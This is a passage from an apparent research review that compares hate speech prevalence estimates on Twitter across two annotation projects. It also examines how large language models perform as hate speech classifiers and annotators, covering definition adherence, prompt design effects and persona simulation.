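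Whether datasets neglect political hate also depends on how their creators define hate speech. A team that does not count political groups as protected groups would be right not to label tweets attacking them as hate.

### Two definitions applied to the same day

The 2026 audit allows a partial check because its annotators followed Twitter's own policy, which does not protect political groups. The team again used tweets from that day in September 2022. For each of the same eight languages and four countries, they took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to early likes, replies and shares, 540,000 in all. Only the random tweets can show how common hate is. Of the 240,000 random tweets in the language samples, 706 (0.29%) were hateful.

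That figure weights each language equally. English accounts for about half of the original tweets in the eight languages, and only 0.19% of the English sample was hateful. Weighted by the number of tweets in each language, the hateful share would be about 0.23%.

The table compares the two projects for the samples where the *HateDay* paper gives the share of hate.

| Sample | Hateful in *HateDay* | Hateful in the 2026 audit | Best average precision, *HateDay* | Best average precision, audit |
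|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The German results show how much the definition of hate speech can matter. In *HateDay*, about 200 of the 20,000 German tweets (1%) were hateful, and 66% of those attacked political groups. Without the political hate, about 68 hateful tweets remain, or 0.34%. The audit found 74 hateful tweets among 30,000, or 0.25%. Dropping political hate therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the fall from about 1% to 0.25%.

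The remaining 0.09 points could have several causes. If the two samples were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. With overlap, changed labels would explain more of the difference, and the samples probably do overlap. Tonneau and colleagues refer to their random samples as the *HateDay* dataset, and annotators checked exactly one third of the tweets for scams and adult content, which would fit if each sample combined 10,000 new tweets with 20,000 from the earlier project. The policy's list of protected groups may also have excluded some smaller categories that *HateDay* recorded, such as occupation and social class.

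The same explanation does not fit India, where new tweets or new labels must account for some of the fall. If 41% of the hate in *HateDay*'s Indian tweets was religious, religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of those tweets. That is more than the 0.56% the audit found for all hate, even though both definitions protect religious groups.

In Kenya, the number of hateful tweets rose from 31 in 20,000 to 59 in 30,000 despite the narrower definition. One possible reason is that the audit's first author reviewed the label of every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. In *HateDay*, one vote was never enough to label a tweet hateful. Of the 423 hateful tweets in the audit's analysis of removals, 169 had one vote for hate, 151 had two and 103 had three. A majority vote would have rejected the 169 tweets with one vote, which were 40% of the total. The review must therefore have added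 hateful labels as well as removing them, and the audit does not report how many it removed.

The labels are also uncertain, since only about a quarter of these tweets got a hateful vote from all three annotators. Agreement varied by language, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for English, compared with 0.64 for the sample of tweets from the United States. Agreement may be lower for the English sample partly because its tweets come from all over the world, which makes them harder for any three annotators to judge.

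Nigeria has the most puzzling result. A detector built for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 0.31 in *HateDay* but at most 0.05 in the audit, where no detector scored higher. Hate was somewhat rarer under the new labels, but probably not by enough to explain the drop. The *HateDay* guidelines drew partly on the definition and instructions behind that detector's training data, so the audit's switch to Twitter's policy may have removed an advantage. There were also very few hateful tweets, about 60 in *HateDay* and 51 in the audit.

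An estimate of how common hate is on Twitter is therefore of limited use without its definition of hate and its labelling procedure. Both estimates here use tweets from the same day, so the fall from 0.7% to 0.29% does not mean that Twitter became less hateful.

### Ranking tweets for human review

Detectors that make too many errors to remove posts automatically can still help moderators decide what to read first. In the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best detector for their language scored highest. Moderators reading in random order would have to read about half of all tweets to find as many.

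If moderators read the top 3.2% of tweets and find half of the hate, most of what they read will still be harmless. Only about 4.5% of those tweets (0.145 / 3.2), or about one in 22, will be hateful. The detector flags about 3.1% of harmless tweets at this cutoff.

On a dataset with 20% hate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%. If precision were at least 80% for the highest-ranked half of the hateful posts, and no worse than chance for the rest, average precision would be at least 0.5. Perspective's actual average precision on the academic datasets in the eight languages was 0.44. This supports the earlier estimate that detectors rank random tweets at least as well as academic posts, though the comparison is approximate because it combines languages and assumes a share of hate for the academic data.

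Finding most of the hate takes much more reading. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues calculated the share of all tweets that moderators would have to review as

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

Moderators would have to read at least 10% of each day's tweets to find more than 80% of the hate. In English, that would be 5.1 million tweets a day. By reading 10%, they would find between 70% and 90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. By reading 1%, they would find between 20% and 40% in most samples. These results apply to public detectors used on the text alone. Platforms have their own detectors and can also use user reports, the poster's history and the surrounding conversation.

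Offensive tweets remained the largest source of false alarms in the audit, making up 38% of the tweets scored in the top 0.5%. The team also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model, which likewise achieved high recall only with very low precision.

### What one day cannot cover

Both projects describe a single day on a single platform. News events change whom people attack, so the 66% share of political hate in German might have been very different in another month. A sample from one day also cannot show whether detectors get worse as language changes. Tonneau and colleagues cite studies from 2016 to 2022 that also found a low share of hate, including one of online debates in Ethiopia and one of other online communities. Even if the share is similar elsewhere, detectors may rank posts differently on a platform with longer posts or other kinds of conversation.

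The annotators judged only text, so they missed hate in images and videos. The country samples are less representative than the language samples, because the researchers could determine the country of only about a quarter of users.

The original project collected each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter may have already removed some hate. To check this, Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that call for killing a racial or religious group. Only five of the 90 matching tweets were violent hate. Those five show that Twitter did not immediately remove all of the most explicit calls for violence. The other matches, about 94%, were false alarms, which shows the limits of keyword sampling.

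A random sample of posts also differs from what people see. About two thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit's language samples had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of the total engagement. By the audit's estimate, someone who reads 200 random tweets a day would see about one hateful tweet a day in French and one every five days in Portuguese. In a UNESCO survey that *HateDay* cites, two thirds of social media users said they often encounter hate speech. Both findings can be right if feeds promote divisive posts or people define hate more broadly than the annotators did.

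The small number of hateful tweets is the hardest limitation to overcome. The audit's random English sample contains 58, too few to compare detectors reliably or to study how they handle each target group. At that rate, annotators would have to label about 520,000 random English tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. With three annotators per tweet, that is nearly as many labels as the whole audit collected for eight languages and four countries.

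## Large language models as classifiers and annotators, 2024–2026

A large language model can classify posts from a written definition, without a training set of labelled posts. Keyword sampling therefore can't skew what the detector learns, and a team whose policy changes can edit the prompt instead of relabelling thousands of posts. But the model has already learned some idea of hate speech from its training text, and that idea may differ from the definition in the prompt. Researchers also still need human labels to check the model's answers.

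### GPT-5.1 on ordinary tweets

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their random samples of tweets from one day. Their prompt defined hate speech, listed five common forms of it, and asked for a 1 if the tweet was hateful and a 0 otherwise. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The paper plots both measures for each language but does not give the numbers.

Precision would differ between languages even if the model worked equally well in all of them, because hateful tweets are more common in some languages' samples. The last column of the table shows the precision of a hypothetical model that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others in every language.

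| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Best average precision of other detectors | Precision of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 20% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 17% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 9% |
| German | 74 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 9% |
| English | 58 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 5% |
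| Portuguese | 32 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 4% |

To reach 50% precision in English with the same recall, a model could wrongly flag only about one in 650 harmless tweets. Recall is also uncertain because there are few hateful tweets. In Portuguese, detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by about three percentage points.

Some of GPT-5.1's false positives may come from a mismatch between the annotators' definition of hate speech and the one in the prompt. Annotators looked for incitement to violence or a direct attack on a protected group. The prompt's definition also included praise for hateful leaders and subtle or implicit negativity towards a group. Flagging a tweet that fitted only this wider definition counted as an error, even though the model had followed its instructions. The prompt also asked for a yes-or-no answer. Asking for a score instead might have let the researchers adjust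 the cutoff and trade some recall for higher precision.

Smaller models also did poorly in earlier tests, such as those of Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B on the *HateDay* tweets. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with between 3.8 and 10.7 billion parameters on Measuring Hate Speech, where annotators could answer "hate", "not hate" or "maybe". Accuracy ranged from 57% to 75% and macro-averaged F1 from 0.40 to 0.53. These scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, because current models are much larger.

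### Whether models adopt the definition they are given

GPT-5.1 was given the annotators' exact definition of hate speech but might still have labelled posts by a different one. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine older models for this problem, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. Its five main datasets were Davidson's tweets, OLID, comments on Fox News stories, chat from online games, and forum comments labelled for toxicity. Each model labelled 1,000 posts from each dataset, first with only the category name, such as "toxic" or "hateful", and then with the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both added to the prompt. Other prompts used a definition from a different dataset.

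The correct definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because the labels are yes or no, each change either corrects an error or creates one, so the net gain of 1.7 points implies that the definition corrected the labels of about 6.5% of posts and introduced errors in about 4.8%.

Casanova and colleagues concentrate on the corrections, which they measure with a rescue rate:

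rescue rate = P(correct with a fuller prompt | wrong with the category name alone)

The rescue rate across models and prompts was 34.8%. Errors made with high confidence were harder to correct. The rescue rate was 51.8% when the model had reported 60% to 70% confidence, and 20.8% when it had reported more than 90%. In a separate test, three rounds of prompting that ended with a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of errors.

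The researchers conclude that models tend to stick to their first decision. However, some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, and the human labels wrong. If annotators misapplied a definition and the model applied it correctly, a fuller prompt should not change the model's answer. The model would probably also be confident about such posts, which could partly explain why confident answers are harder to correct.

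The next table gives the results for each definition. The second column is the bias in the share of posts flagged, relative to the dataset's own definition.

| Definition in the prompt | Bias in share flagged, in points | Accuracy | Average confidence | Labels changed from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Reference | 82.0% | 88.1% | 11.3% |
| Hate speech (Davidson's tweets) | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% | 23.1% |
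| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% | 17.5% |
| Toxicity (GameTox, the gaming dataset) | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% | 15.4% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Toxicity in general | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% | 9.2% |
| Toxicity in games, including any disruptive behaviour | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% | 13.3% |

The share of posts that models flagged was about 25 points lower with Davidson's narrow definition than with the broadest one, so models do respond to the definition in the expected direction. Their confidence hardly changed, so it can't be used to detect a wrong definition in a prompt.

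The accuracy column doesn't measure how faithfully the models followed a substituted definition, because the labels still reflect the original one. A model would lose accuracy by applying the substitute perfectly but not by ignoring it. A better test would use posts that people had labelled under both definitions and check whether the model's answers change on the same posts as the human labels. *HateDay* and the later Twitter audit could provide such posts, since they probably share many tweets but define hate differently.

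Casanova and colleagues also argue that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because accuracy varied by 17 points between definitions and by only 5 between models. The 17-point figure appears to come from the Fox News comments alone, where accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4%. Averaged over the datasets, the two choices matter about equally, since accuracy varied by 6.2 points between the substituted definitions and by 6.6 points between models given only the category name.

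The researchers tested the models' existing understanding of each category by asking them to explain it in their own words, for instance what makes content toxic. They used text-comparison models to measure how close each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Closer explanations were associated with higher accuracy after adjusting for differences between datasets (correlation 0.41 across 54 pairs of models and datasets, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). The ability to complete posts from memory did not predict accuracy. A team could compare models' explanations with its own definition to choose a model before labelling any posts. However, the analysis did not adjust for the models' general ability, and a better model might both write a fuller explanation and label posts more accurately.

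Following a policy faithfully is also not enough when a post lacks the information the policy requires. The audit *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, for which the right decision may depend on who wrote the post, and the text often doesn't show this.

### How prompt design changes the labels

The layout of a form affects human labels, and the layout of a prompt has a similar effect on models. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 of Davidson's tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The models included GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The definitions stayed the same, but the team varied three features of the task:

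- whether the model gave both labels in one answer, with either one first, or in separate answers
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence.

These choices give 12 designs, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each one. Median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 between designs. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

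Reiter and colleagues estimated how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in the share of hateful tweets. The last column of the table shows each squared standard deviation divided by the total.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation, in points | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which 3,000 tweets are in the sample | 0.86 | 1% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 0.38 | Under 1% |
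| Design of the task | 5.72 | 40% |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | 59% |

They summarise the result as a design effect:

design effect = total variance / sampling variance

The design effect for hate speech is 110.6, but it depends heavily on sample size. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the sampling variance would be ten times as large and the design effect would be about 12. With 30,000 tweets, the design effect would be about 1,100. The standard deviations are more useful because they show that labelling more tweets with a single prompt and model barely reduces the uncertainty.

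The paper also compares models with the people who labelled the same tweets on five different forms. The share of hate speech labels had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the human forms and 5.1 across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence. But each human figure averages nearly 9,000 judgements from many people, so individual reactions to a form tend to cancel out, while the model figure includes the effect of each design on individual models. For instance, showing six tweets at once raised the share of hate labels for three models and lowered it for four.

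Averaging the seven models reduces these effects. Asking for both labels together instead of separately raised the average share of hate labels by 2.3 points when offensive language came first and lowered it by 0.7 points when hate came first. Showing six tweets at once raised it by 1.8 points. If these effects simply add up, the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across the six designs, less than the figure for human annotators. Researchers estimating how common hate is would therefore do better to combine several models and designs than to rely on one.

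Discarding low-confidence labels is unlikely to solve the problem. On average, a model's stated confidence differed by 5 to 6 points from how often its labels agreed with those it gave under another design. For hate speech, the gap was 16 points when its labels were compared with an individual human annotator's. Confidence also changed with the prompt. For offensive language, it was 6.6 points lower on average when the prompt contained six tweets at once.

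### Disagreement between moderation systems

The choice of system also affects how individual posts are classified. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, the test sentences combined the word "all" or "some", the name of a group, and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also called for exclusion or harm.

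Of the systems compared, Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech. The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about attacks based on education, class or interests. They also differed widely on sentences about Christians. Many policies protect race and gender but not education, so different definitions of hate speech probably explain part of the disagreement. That explanation fits the sentences about Christians less well, since most policies protect religion.

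The results show that a platform could change which groups it protects in practice by switching suppliers, even if its written policy stayed the same. The systems may disagree more or less often about ordinary posts than about these test sentences, which are artificial and always name their target.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model could imitate different kinds of people, researchers could use it to estimate how groups missing from a dataset would label the posts. Giorgi and colleagues tested this on Measuring Hate Speech, which has about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators and records the traits of both the annotators and the targeted groups.

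They began with the human labels. For each combination of annotator trait and target group, they compared labels for the same posts from people with and without the trait. If o is the number of comparisons in which people with the trait gave the more hateful label, u the number in which they gave the less hateful one, and n the number of all comparisons, the two main measures are:

intensity = (o − u) / (o + u)

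prevalence = (o + u) / n

If people with a trait are stricter in 150 of 1,000 comparisons and more lenient in 50, prevalence is 0.20 and intensity is 0.50. Both measures compare two groups, so neither requires a correct answer.

For 16 of the 29 traits that annotators and targets could share, annotators labelled attacks on their own group significantly differently from outsiders. They were stricter for ten traits and more lenient for six, mostly by small margins. This fits the mixed results of *ModelCitizens*. Across all targets, older and religious annotators tended to label posts as more hateful, while younger annotators and atheists tended to label them as less hateful. Of all 1,950 combinations of annotator and target traits, 900 (46%) showed a significant difference. That number is probably too high, because each person labelled about 17 posts and the test treats the labels as independent.

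The researchers then had a language model, Solar, relabel every post. For each human label, the prompt gave Solar the traits of the person who had assigned it, such as age, gender, religion and politics. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations (3%) showed a significant difference in Solar's labels. In 36 combinations, a significant difference appeared in both the human and the Solar labels, but the intensities were not closely correlated (−0.105, with a 95% interval from about −0.42 to 0.23). The other three models gave similar results.

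Some of the differences that did appear resemble stereotypes. With a Christian persona, Solar labeled attacks on bisexual people as less hateful (intensity −0.84). With a gay persona, it labeled attacks on men as more hateful (0.89). A panel of simulated annotators could therefore add biases that the real groups don't have.

The test is somewhat unfair to the model because two groups can differ on average even when the most likely answer is the same for both. A model that could predict each group's range of answers perfectly, but always gave the most likely one, would show no difference between them. A better test would ask newer models what share of each group would call the post hateful. Still, the current evidence gives no reason to replace members of a group with a model that imitates them.

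### Scoring models against labels that vary

Most of these studies measure accuracy as agreement with human labels, which are themselves unreliable. Suppose people label 90% of posts correctly and a model labels 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The model will agree with the human labels on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

of the posts. A second model that is right only 90% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the people would score 100%. The test would rank the worse model first.

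Reiter and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.54 between the models' labels and the human majority. On the same tweets, Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels of people using different annotation forms ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The comparison is rough because the models' figure also includes offensive language, but it suggests that models may already agree with people about as well as one small panel agrees with another. A score above that level could just mean that a model has learned one panel's habits.

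Errors in the labels probably don't explain most of GPT-5.1's low precision on Twitter, though. In the audit's analysis of removals, an individual annotator voted for hate on only about 61% of the 423 hateful tweets. Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many animals they never caught, with a formula that gives a minimum for the number missed in three attempts:

missed ≥ (2/3) × (caught once)² / (2 × caught twice)

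Based on the 169 tweets with one vote and 151 with two, all three annotators missed an estimated minimum of about 63 hateful tweets, equal to 15% of the 423. The same rate would add about nine hateful tweets to the 58 already labelled in the English sample. If a model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless tweets, it would have about 600 false positives, so relabelling nine of them as hateful would hardly change its precision. The estimate would be too low if all three annotators tended to overlook the same kinds of hate.

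Rereading only the posts on which a model and the annotators disagree favours the model. Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, trained a classifier that matched 94% of the human labels in a test set from Measuring Hate Speech. Yang then reread some of the disagreements and sided with the classifier 70% of the time. Taken at face value, this would raise its accuracy to about 98%. But the check could only raise the score, because it left out posts on which the classifier and the annotators made the same mistake. A fairer review would include a random sample of the agreements and hide which label came from the model.

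Some designs avoid the problem by using no human labels. Reiter and colleagues compared a model's labels across prompts, and Fasching and Lelkes compared the labels of several systems. These tests measure only consistency, and a program could be perfectly consistent by flagging every post, hateful or not. *HateCheck* uses posts written to have a clear label, so it has to leave out disputed ones. For those, researchers can ask a large panel to label each post, then score the model and each panel member against the labels of the other members. This shows whether the model agrees with the panel as well as another person would, but not whether the panel has applied the policy correctly.
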